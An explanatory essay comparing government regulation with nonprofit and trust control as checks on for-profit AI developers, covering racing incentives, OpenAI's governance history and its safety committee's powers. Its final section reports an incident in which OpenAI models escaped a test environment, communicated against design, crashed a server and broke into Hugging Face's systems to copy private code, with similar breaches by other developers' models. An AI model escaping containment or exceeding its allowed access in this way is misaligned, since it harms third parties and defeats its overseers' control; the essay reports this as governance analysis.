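# Government regulation and nonprofit governance as counterweights to for-profit AI developers

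## What a counterweight to profit-seeking AI developers would have to do

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They compete for customers, staff and capital, and a company that releases a better model before its rivals can earn a great deal from the lead. When a model causes harm, much of the loss can fall on people outside the company. If criminals use one to shut down a hospital's computers, for example, the patients and the hospital bear most of the loss.

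A counterweight to a for-profit AI developer is a body that can make the developer act against its commercial interest when the public interest requires it. A state might do this from outside by regulating the company, or a nonprofit might do it from inside by controlling the company.

### Why a sensible company may release a dangerous model

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. It can distort a developer's decision even when the developer judges the risk correctly. Suppose that releasing a new model today would earn its developer $2 billion in profit and give customers $3 billion of value beyond what they pay. There is also a 1% chance that the model causes a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. Counting everybody, the release loses $5 billion on average. But the developer does not expect to pay for harm that nobody can trace to it, or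 for more than it owns. If it expects to bear a tenth of the expected harm, or $1 billion, it still comes out $1 billion ahead on average, so it releases the model.

Now suppose that half a year of testing would cut the chance of disaster to 0.2%. Waiting costs the developer $0.5 billion in profit and its customers about as much. Without a rival, the developer would test, because its share of the expected harm falls by $0.8 billion. Then suppose a second developer has an equally good model and whoever releases alone takes most of the market, so that the one that releases now earns $3 billion in profit and the one that waits earns $0.5 billion. The table shows one developer's expected profit in billions of dollars, after subtracting its own tenth of the harm.

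| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer tests first | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Developer releases now | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Each developer earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. So both release now and earn $1.0 billion each, although they would have earned $1.3 billion each if both had tested. For society as a whole, the expected result is a loss of $10 billion instead of a gain of $4 billion.

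With the same numbers, a developer without a rival would choose to test once it bore more than about 6% of the harm it caused, but one with a rival would have to bear about 19%. Stricter liability could in principle close that gap, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it uncertain whether existing liability law can do so for general-purpose AI. Victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread among the developer, the firms that build on its model and the people who use it.

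*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) described a race to the bottom in which companies keep cutting their spending on safety until winning is barely worth it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence for this mechanism. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. They were people playing a stylised game, not executives with a reputation to lose, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is among real companies.

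*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much of the risk from racing comes from the contest to be first and how much from an externality, which is that each developer counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. In this economic model, three developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all three. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists. Under a common rule that binds them all, they take 69 months. The contest explains about 65% of the resulting difference in risk if going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if that chance is 25%.

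Those figures are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, while surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10%. Below about 12%, the model can no longer reproduce the racing speed it assumes. But the logic, which the small table above shares, still holds. A company can want to be careful and know that its rivals want the same, yet still not wait.

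### OpenAI as one answer

OpenAI began as an attempt to solve this problem by building a different kind of developer. In 2015 the leading company that openly aimed to build human-level AI was DeepMind, which Google owned. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman, then at the startup investor Y Combinator, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk spent weeks discussing their fear of such technology in the hands of profit-seeking corporations. Musk later testified that they had meant OpenAI as a "counterpoint" to DeepMind, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). His testimony calls for caution because he was suing OpenAI and owned a competitor, and the jury found that he had sued too late without deciding what the founders had promised. But emails from 2015 support his account on this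 point. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that in May Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it had better be "someone other than Google", and proposed that the technology should belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit".

The plan would also have required the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman said in a November 2015 email, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, that the bylaws would contain this rule and researchers' contracts would refer to it. Musk thought that paying staff partly in Y Combinator stock would muddy their incentives, and suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it instead.

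OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company that would create value "for everyone rather than shareholders". Its funders had committed $1 billion, a figure Musk had pressed for because he feared that $100 million would look hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's budgets. Actual donations came to only $130.5 million, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter against OpenAI's later restructuring. By early 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit.

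In this history, "counterweight" can mean a board that can stop a release, which fits the definition above, or a competitor with better motives. Musk used the word in the second sense in early 2018, when he wrote in an email that OpenAI later released that the chance of being "a counterweight to Google is small". A competitor with better motives does not restrain other developers just by existing, and if it has to keep up with them, it adds to the race. In Gan's model, which assumes that the total danger at any given pace stays fixed as developers enter, two developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four or five put in the maximum of 95%.

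Openness might have solved this problem. In the same model, developers slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their findings immediately, because none can then get ahead. OpenAI promised in 2015 to encourage publication and share its patents, but within a month its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told the other founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to their goal. Openness would also have worked only if OpenAI's rivals published too.

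Government regulation is the other possible counterweight, and Altman did not present the nonprofit as a replacement for it. In the same May 2015 email, he wrote that the new organisation would comply with and "aggressively support all regulation".

### The legal forms

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who run it for the shareholders' benefit. Investors in a startup with venture-capital backing usually also take board seats and shares with special rights. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that investors can use these to influence who runs the company and whether it is sold.

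A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn as much as it can, but it may not give the surplus to the people who control it, beyond reasonable pay for their work. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named this rule the nondistribution constraint. Jones, in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, cites Harvard University as an obvious example of a very rich charity. Jones also describes a way around the rule that matters for AI. Since 1998, US tax law has let a charity form a partnership with private investors and pay them profits, provided that the partnership's design keeps the charity working for the public. A charity's directors owe their duties to its purpose, and in most cases only they and the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

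The Delaware Code defines a public benefit corporation, or PBC, as a for-profit corporation that intends to produce a public benefit. It can pay its shareholders like any other for-profit corporation, but section 365 of the code requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Under the same section, that stated benefit does not give directors a duty that members of the public could enforce.

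For more than a decade, nobody knew how a court would interpret these duties. The first Delaware ruling came on 29 July 2026, in a dispute over a financing deal at MPower Financing. The court held that PBC directors who approve a change of control do not have to get the highest value for stockholders, as reported in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). Directors must still balance competing interests, but they largely decide how much weight to give each one, because Delaware courts do not second-guess careful business decisions made without a conflict of interest. In the example above, a charity whose purpose was public safety would have to take the full $10 billion of expected harm seriously. A PBC's board could do the same, but it would also have to weigh the $1 billion that shareholders stood to gain.

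In a trust, trustees manage property for someone else, normally a person who can sue if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust, such as Anthropic's, serves a declared aim instead and need not have beneficiaries, so its founder, or failing that a court, must appoint someone to enforce it. Nonprofit control means that a charity or purpose trust appoints a company's directors or can overrule some of its decisions. The company may be a public benefit corporation (PBC), as Anthropic is.

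Regulation means binding rules that a state makes and enforces, for instance through fines, licences or bans. Private governance covers rules for companies that non-state bodies make or check, including rules the companies write for themselves. Examples include nonprofit control, a developer's published safety policy, and an audit by an outside firm that the developer hires. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on whether such measures work in the long run.

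### Five tests

Whatever its legal form, a counterweight has to find out that a release is dangerous and then change what the company does, at the company's expense. Five questions test whether it can do this. A strong answer to one does not make up for failure on another, since detecting a danger protects nobody if the counterweight cannot change what the company does.

1. Does the body see what happens inside the company? Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up along the way and how a model did in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. They also run models in-house that are more capable than anything they sell, so an outsider who studies only the public product is looking at the wrong one.

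2. Can it judge what it sees? This takes staff who understand the models, and even they work with poor instruments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tests that fail to predict behaviour in real use, and experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Somebody has to be able to tell a reassuring result from an uninformative one.

3. Can it compel a change? Advice is useful, but the test is whether the body can delay a release, withdraw a model or replace the people in charge when the company objects. The power has to hold up in practice as well as on paper, and that depends partly on who can go to court if the company ignores it.

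4. Is it independent of the company's money? Shareholders are the obvious source of pressure, and perhaps not the main one. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the greater danger at AI companies comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who hold a stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. A charity whose wealth consists of the company's shares has a similar problem. So does an official who hopes for a job in the industry or a politician who needs its donations.

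5. Does it cover all developers? If only one of the two companies in the invented example tests its model, the total expected harm falls from $20 billion to $12 billion; if both do, it falls to $4 billion. Gan finds a weaker effect still. When one of three developers slows to the coordinated pace, the others slow only partway, and the industry gets 27% of the reduction in risk that the same limit would bring if it bound everyone. National borders make this the hardest of the five for anyone to meet in full, because companies can move to a country with looser rules and a model built in one country can do its damage in another.

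## The arguments for the state and for nonprofits in its place

The case for the state starts from the fact that a law binds every developer that does business where it applies, while a company's board, however public-spirited its members are, has authority over only one company. The case also assumes that only a state can compel disclosure, punish, or claim to decide on behalf of everyone an AI model might harm.

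### The case for the state

Binding every developer matters because developers are racing each other. In the invented example with two developers, both earn more under a law that makes them both test than they do in the race, so each has a reason to support the law as long as it binds the other. If a nonprofit makes only one of them test, the other takes most of the market. The state's advantage is smaller with foreign developers. A law can keep a foreign model off the domestic market, but it can do little about what the developer does elsewhere.

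A regulator can also demand documents and test results under threat of a penalty, so it does not have to rely on an executive's candour. OpenAI's nonprofit board got its information mainly from the chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, who sat on the board from 2021 to 2023, said in a podcast that Altman had not told it that ChatGPT was about to come out in November 2022. She and other directors learned of the launch on Twitter, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). Toner said that the board could no longer trust him. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) counts a register of frontier models among the basic tools that a legal system needs to make and apply rules on AI.

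In the example, a developer gains $0.7 billion by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. The expected fine would have to exceed that gain to deter it, so a regulator that catches half of all violations would have to charge more than $1.4 billion. A nonprofit board cannot impose fines. Its heaviest sanction is to dismiss the people in charge, as OpenAI's board did when it fired Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees demanded his return, Microsoft announced that it would hire him, and he was back within a week.

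Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, called meaningful self-regulation through clever corporate forms "a chimera". They saw no credible way for AI companies to commit to moving slowly. They also pointed to cybersecurity, where the US government kept to voluntary frameworks long after the danger of insecure software was obvious. Companies had little reason to delay a product to make it secure, and the Biden administration eventually called for holding software makers to account. The cybersecurity example strengthens their case because it does not depend on the OpenAI board dispute.

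Toner and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and fellow director who had also voted to dismiss Altman, reached the same conclusion from their time on the board. In *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board*, published in The Economist, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that mechanisms like OpenAI's "will not suffice", even with every advantage. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the two had left, replied in the same magazine. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing Altman. Each pair was defending its own side of the dispute. If Taylor and Summers are right, there was no danger that the board failed to stop. But the board had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive and could not make the dismissal last, which is a problem whatever its reasons were.

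The premise about democratic authority differs from the others because it concerns who should decide. Engineers can estimate what half a year of testing would cost and how much it would reduce the chance of a disaster, but they have no special standing to decide how much danger other people should accept for a better product. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that when industry regulates itself, private companies choose values for everybody else, and that only government can close this "democratic gap". The concession carries some weight because Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes private governance of AI.

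These arguments concern what a state could do, and leave open whether any actual government is fast, competent and honest enough to do it. Lostri and colleagues expressly decline to say whether top-down regulation is the right strategy all things considered. The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation* reports that Toner and McCauley also had concerns in their article, and wanted policymakers to act independently of the leading AI companies and avoid rules that weigh too heavily on small ones.

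### Galbraith's countervailing power

The idea that a powerful company needs an organised opponent predates AI. In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that a few large firms dominated many American industries and that competition no longer set their prices. He argued that these firms were instead restrained by the strength of the people they dealt with, which he called countervailing power. Unions, for example, allowed workers to bargain with a steel company when none could do so alone. Large retailers and farmers' cooperatives gave buyers and sellers of goods similar bargaining power.

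Galbraith thought the state should help weaker groups organise and then let them bargain, rather than be the main opponent itself. He called this help "perhaps the major domestic peacetime function of the federal government". O'Connor (2014), in *Postwar Liberalism and "American Capitalism"*, reads the theory as a way to avoid the old dispute over big government, because it gives the state a definite job without putting it in charge of the economy.

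The theory fits frontier AI badly in one respect, because some of the people a model can harm have nothing to withhold from its developer. Galbraith's unions and retailers could withhold something the company needed, such as labour or shelf space. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients have no dealings with the model's developer. The groups that can withhold something from a developer are its engineers, its investors and its suppliers of computing power, and at OpenAI in 2023 the employees and Microsoft used that leverage against the nonprofit board. So a state that followed Galbraith would have to give outsiders organised representation, perhaps by granting a nonprofit legal powers that it could not win by bargaining. Otherwise the state would have to restrain the developer directly.

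### Who holds the substitution claim

The substitution claim is that nonprofit or other private governance can do the state's job, either by replacing the state (the strong form) or by filling in until it acts (the weak form). Hardly anyone defends the strong form outright.

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, comes closest. In The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025), he argues that private governance can be more agile and accountable than experiments by US states. Users can leave a company whose rules they dislike, whereas a person in Maine cannot vote out the officials of another state whose AI law reaches across its borders. But he is criticizing state legislation, he assumes a healthy market with many competitors, and he still wants "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies get lighter rules in return for sharing information with the government.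 Customer choice also leaves a gap in safety, because customers who gain from an immediate release will tend to reward it, and the people who would suffer from a disaster may not be customers.

According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), the libertarian writer Adam Thierer would limit government to enforcing existing laws and helping industry with voluntary standards. Even this leaves a role for courts and prosecutors. Winter and Bullock reply that a technology with military uses on the scale of nuclear fission would need at least some new law, since nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons.

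Dean Ball makes the weak form of the case for private governance in *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He argues that America should "for now" rely on private governance at least as much as on law, because nobody yet knows how to measure whether an AI system is safe or reliable, and governments should generally not pursue goals they cannot define. He wants transparency rules and government oversight of the private bodies, and he admits that trusting the industry is a risk. He has also proposed a statute that would let developers opt in to private oversight. He compares present AI policy to a crew on its way to Mars that worries about environmental permits before it has worked out how to grow food. One reader replied that permits would quickly become urgent if somebody planned to poison the colony's water.

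In her 2018 talk *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*, the governance researcher Jade Leung said that AI companies should take the lead but were "insufficient", because they cannot pass laws and are poorly placed to monitor their own compliance. *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs*, a research agenda, likewise holds that good corporate governance has to complement regulation and cannot replace it.

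### The arguments for private governance

These writers mostly have companies, standards bodies and insurers in mind, and only some of their claims apply to a charity that controls a company. Leung's main argument is that the companies building frontier models are closest to the technology. They have the experts and see results as they come in, while governments, in her view, either restrict the technology out of fear or do too little too late. The research agenda adds that no regulator can fully understand the confidential workings of every developer. Both points are sound, but the company's staff hold this knowledge, and a nonprofit board gets it only if someone passes it on. OpenAI's directors, for example, found out about ChatGPT from Twitter.

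Private bodies can also act faster than governments. Frazier notes that Google can change a policy without notice-and-comment rulemaking, the procedure in which a US agency publishes a draft rule and considers the public's objections. Ball argues that democracies deliberately make governments slow and predictable because governments can seize property and imprison people, while a body without those powers can safely experiment. However, a developer can also ignore a body that lacks those powers.

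Private rules can sometimes prepare the way for public ones. Leung cites companies that make DNA to order, which began voluntarily screening customers in case somebody wanted to build something harmful. The practice became US policy a couple of years after most of the American companies had adopted it, which is what supporters of the weak form of the substitution claim hope will happen. Cybersecurity is a counterexample, because its voluntary stage lasted for decades. Winter and Bullock accept much of Ball's case against detailed early rules, but they want governments to use the wait to hire experts and set up secure testing, at almost any expense. That work takes years, so it will be too late to begin once the danger is plain.

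A third attraction of nonprofits is their distance from electoral politics. A politician who faces an election next year may prefer a useful new product now to protection against an unlikely disaster, while a board with no voters can take a longer view. In *Just Giving*, the political philosopher Rob Reich defends foundations on similar grounds, arguing that they can pay for "discovery", meaning innovations whose results may take a long time to appear. But a board without voters may still depend on others, as OpenAI's did when it gave way to employees and a business partner within days.

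Finally, a company can apply its own rules in every country where it operates, while national governments face a global problem, which Leung calls a scale mismatch. A nonprofit that governs a company keeps its authority over that company even in countries with no AI law. It has no authority over other companies, however, and Leung acknowledged in answer to a question that some companies may care a great deal about safety while others do not and get away with it.

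Leung's account of why companies would govern themselves well contains the best reason to doubt the strong form. She assumes that companies care about profit, and so behave responsibly partly to keep customers and employees and partly to stop governments from imposing something worse. If the state permanently gave up regulating, the second motive would disappear.

### What theories of the nonprofit predict

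In 1975, the economist Burton Weisbrod explained why nonprofits exist alongside markets and governments. Markets undersupply public goods such as clean air because people benefit whether or not they pay. Governments supply these goods too, but elected politicians provide roughly the amount the median voter wants. Suppose five voters would like the state to spend $0, $10, $20, $60 and $100 per person on preventing AI disasters. In a majority vote, $20 beats any other amount, so the voters who wanted $60 and $100 get less than they want. They can pool their own money in a nonprofit. Salamon and Toepler (2015), in *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation*, describe Weisbrod's nonprofits as gap-fillers funded by donations from dissatisfied voters.

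OpenAI's start as a charity with a few worried and wealthy backers fits this theory. But the theory also suggests a limit on how far such a charity can grow, because it would rely mainly on donations, and OpenAI's founders soon needed far more than donors gave. A worried minority can fund safety research beyond what the state provides, but it cannot use its money to restrain a company it does not control. Weisbrod proposed measuring how public a nonprofit is by the share of its income that comes from donations, and a charity that gets most of its income from a stake in an AI company would score low.

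Henry Hansmann's theory, which *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* calls the leading economic explanation, is that buyers have more reason to trust a nonprofit when they cannot tell whether they got what they paid for. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives two examples: a donor who pays for famine relief abroad does not see the food arrive, and the relatives of a nursing-home patient see little of the care. A for-profit supplier could cut corners and keep the savings, whereas the nondistribution constraint gives a nonprofit's managers less reason to cheat.

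AI safety seems to fit Hansmann's theory well, because neither customers nor the public can inspect a model's training or its internal tests. The theory predicts that people will trust a nonprofit developer more, and that they will be right to. It applies poorly to a charity with a for-profit company under it, because investors and employees who hold shares in that company gain when it skimps on safety, even if the charity itself cannot distribute profits. The theory is also disputed for ordinary nonprofits. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that they are not generally more trustworthy, and argues that the usual comparison of what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating is a methodological mistake.

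Lester Salamon, who studied the nonprofit sector, reversed Weisbrod's order of events. He argued that nonprofits often respond to a problem first, because a few committed people can organise more easily than a state can legislate. Nonprofits then typically fail in four ways: they raise too little money, favour some groups over others, let donors decide what is needed, and rely on amateurs. Government can make up for each of these failings, so Salamon expected the two to work together, and in the United States they did. By the late 1980s, nonprofits there received about four times as much from government as from private charity. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Scholar Lester M. Salamon Changed How We Think About the Nonprofit World*, Salamon wrote that government and philanthropy "are in some sense substitutes for each other" but are also partners.

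Of the three theories, Salamon's gives the most useful prediction for AI, which is that nonprofits will move early, run short of what they need and then require the state's help. OpenAI moved early and ran short, but it turned to Microsoft instead of the government. Salamon's evidence comes largely from welfare and social services, where nonprofits usually lack money. A nonprofit that is supposed to restrain a developer mainly lacks information and power, so instead of a grant, the state would have to give it a legal right to see test results or a veto that a court will enforce.

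### Who may decide for the public

Reich's work on philanthropy suggests an objection that would apply even to a nonprofit that had all of this and used it wisely. Writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he points out that a company loses customers if it serves them badly and a politician loses elections, while a large foundation faces neither penalty. Nobody can "unelect" Bill and Melinda Gates, however much their foundation's grants shape American schools. Reich calls big philanthropy a plutocratic element in a democratic society. He is writing about foundations that give money away, but the public cannot vote out the directors of an AI charity either, and their decisions may matter more than a school grant.

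His defence of foundations does not help them much either. An experiment in education can end after a few years, and the public can then adopt or drop it, but nobody can recall a model whose weights anyone can download. The defence does support a board that delays a release, since the public can still have the model later.

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli makes a more radical argument in her book *The Privatized State* (2020). She takes from Kant the view that people are free only if no other private person can decide their rights and duties for them. On this view, a democratic state can settle such questions in everybody's name, but a private organisation cannot, even if it decides well, because it acts for its own purposes. *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (Volokh, 2026) retells her example of WorkOpts, a firm with state contracts to help welfare recipients.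 The contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and find jobs for at least a tenth of them, while its parent company wanted an 8% profit. Caseworkers ended up with far less time for each person. WorkOpts met its contracts on paper, but Cordelli argues that it did not act in the government's name, because it interpreted its duties in light of its profit target. An AI company could interpret "the benefit of humanity" in its charter in the same way.

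Cordelli is writing about governments that hand their own functions to contractors, and no government handed the release of frontier models to OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies normally decide for themselves whether to sell a product. Her argument applies only where a release exposes people to a serious danger that they never agreed to, since the law usually settles how much danger one person may impose on another. In those cases, it counts against an ordinary AI company at least as much as against one that a nonprofit controls, because removing the nonprofit would leave the decision with directors whom shareholders choose.

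The main reply to Cordelli is that real governments do not meet her standard either. Volokh doubts that a polarised democracy, in which each half of the country thinks the other is acting in bad faith, expresses any shared will. If it does not, he writes, "we're just choosing between two different kinds of illegitimacy", and her theory gives no way to compare them. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* extends the point to unelected officials, who also make policy for people who never chose them. Maffettone (2024), in *The Privatized State, Output Legitimacy, and Market Structure*, draws on the experience of Naples to argue that legitimacy depends partly on results, and that people who apply for a benefit care more about a quick and fair decision than about who makes it. Cordelli accepts that a state may have to delegate when its institutions are corrupt or barely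 work.

She also answers that legitimacy comes in degrees and that developed democracies can have enough of it. Volokh responds that this shows only what governments could achieve. His criticism narrows the gap between private bodies and unresponsive states, but voters can still replace a bad government, and a legislature can overrule a nonprofit's board by passing a statute, as Volokh himself stresses about private organisations in general. The board has no such power over the state. A private decision about AI is therefore easiest to defend as provisional, and it stays provisional only while the legislature is still able and willing to overrule it.

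## How nonprofit and trust control over AI companies works in practice

At two frontier developers, a body without shareholders chooses directors of the company. This body is a charity at OpenAI and a purpose trust at Anthropic. The charity has the longer record, which includes a public dispute that it lost.

### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money from investors without letting them run it. The nonprofit's board managed the company, while investors and employees received claims on its profits up to a fixed cap. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Any profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

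Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by campaigners who opposed the restructuring, describes the earlier arrangement. The mission ranked above profit in every decision, and the nonprofit would govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work. Microsoft, the largest investor, had a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have chosen not to sell AGI at all. The nonprofit's ordinary stake was only about 2%, according to reporting from 2023. Most of its financial claim was to profits above the caps, which might never come.

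The caps did little to slow the company down. Until an investor reaches the cap, an extra dollar of profit is worth as much to them as in an ordinary company. In the invented example, where an early release earns $2 billion, nobody would come near a cap of 100 times their investment. The caps determined who would get the profits if OpenAI one day took over much of the economy, while any restraint on a particular release had to come from the board.

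### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Four of its six members voted to remove him: Toner, McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. The other two members were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft had no board seat despite committing about $13 billion, and the employees' stakes entitled them to profits but gave them no say in who ran the company.

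Staff and investors won anyway, because the board had authority over the company but not over the people and computers that made it valuable. Microsoft supplied the computing power, already had a licence to the models, and offered jobs to all the staff. As Fortune (2026) recounts, the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft and the board reversed itself. Employees were also about to sell some of their holdings at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Loyalty to Altman and the lack of an explanation probably mattered too. The board told the public little more than that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within three days, Sutskever himself had signed the employees' letter demanding that the directors resign.

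By then the directors had no good option. If they refused to reinstate Altman, most of the people who built OpenAI's models would continue that work at Microsoft, which no charity controlled. Reinstating him would at least keep a nonprofit formally in charge. They reinstated him, and of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. A better-prepared board might have had a successor whom the staff accepted and reasons it could publish, but it still could not have stopped Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's staff.

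The episode worries the corporate-law scholar Jesse Fried for a different reason. He told Fortune that OpenAI's current directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He does not expect them to do anything crazy soon, but an arrangement of this kind has to work for decades, with successors who may be less congenial. He cites Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker whose independent board had a long fight with its corporate parent. Fried's concern is compatible with the view that the 2023 board was too weak, because the board could not withstand pressure from the company's employees, yet hardly anyone else could hold it to account.

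### OpenAI's control rights since October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation (PBC) and removed its profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. In return for not objecting, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions that preserved part of the nonprofit's control.

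The foundation holds special shares, called Class N, that give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but so can a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, as long as the other shareholders do not remove more than a third of the board within twelve months. If the foundation votes a 26% stake against dismissing a director, the dismissal needs about 90% of the remaining votes. Investors would therefore struggle to remove a director over an ordinary disagreement, but they could do so if nearly all of them thought the director too cautious. The foundation would then have to appoint a replacement.

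On most matters, the directors have the same balancing duty as the directors of any PBC, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In the invented example, a board that followed this rule would have to ignore the $1 billion that shareholders stood to gain from an early release and consider only the effect on the public. The rule's reach therefore depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Under the agreements, these include everything that the Safety and Security Committee decides, but they do not expressly include lobbying, for example, where profit and the mission can also conflict. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it determines which decisions count, according to an update on the first year by Not For Private Gain (2026).

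The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, reviews how the company develops and releases models. It can order safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the risk thresholds that OpenAI has set. If the committee could act only when a model failed those thresholds, the company could limit its power by choosing lenient ones. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings. The foundation is also entitled to the information it needs for its mission, including access to the company's research, models and employees. A September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published describes the committee's powers more fully.

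On paper, one part-time committee can stop the launch of a product that hundreds of millions of people use. No ordinary company gives outsiders that power over its sales. But the foundation and the company have almost the same directors. In September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. If a launch comes before both boards, most directors have to judge it twice, the second time under a stricter duty, and reverse their first decision if it was wrong.

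The foundation also has a large financial stake in the company. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that took 1% off OpenAI's value would cost the charity about $2 billion. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that takes effect only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so if it issued no new shares, its value would have to reach roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that this rewards the charity for speed. The directors do not receive the money themselves, and a charity with $200 billion hardly needs more to do its work. But a conscientious director might find it harder to give up money that can go to curing diseases than to give up a bonus.

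### Two delays and a break-in

Most of what the public knows about the committee's work comes from Musk's lawsuit. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. Many other times, he said, the committee asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for answers delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

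Kolter's sworn testimony is evidence that the committee affects releases, but it does not show how much, because he did not say which models it delayed, for how long or over what danger. The absence of pushback could mean that management respects the committee or that the delays were too short to hurt the company. Outsiders would learn far more from a dispute over a release that OpenAI badly wanted, but none has become public.

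On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models had copied several of Hugging Face's private code repositories. OpenAI has called the incident a potential "warning shot" about loss of control. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from OpenAI's own reports, a conference talk and press coverage.

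| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin to communicate | An OpenAI team notices but does not grasp what it means |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity continues during a test of hacking skills | OpenAI's responders trace it to the test and advise that stopping "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server | OpenAI repairs the fault and resumes testing on 7 July |
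| A weekend in July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI realises that its models are responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it also reports to the police | The public, though not yet the attacker's identity |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models did it | The public |

OpenAI took about a week to realise that the attack had come from its own models, by which time Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests.

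As of September 2026, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had heard about any of this before the break-in. If staff told it nothing, its right to information was of little use when it was most needed. If it knew in June and let the tests go on, it either misjudged the danger or did not act on it. It may also have asked for changes that came too late. These possibilities call for different remedies, but OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee its investigation. After the incident the company slowed some of its training, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. It is also unknown whether the committee asked for the slowdown or approved the restart.

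Not For Private Gain, written by people who work for advocacy groups that fought the restructuring, calls the hack foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to say in hindsight, because a large company sees many odd signals that come to nothing. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems after someone had left them in an environment with no barrier to the outside.

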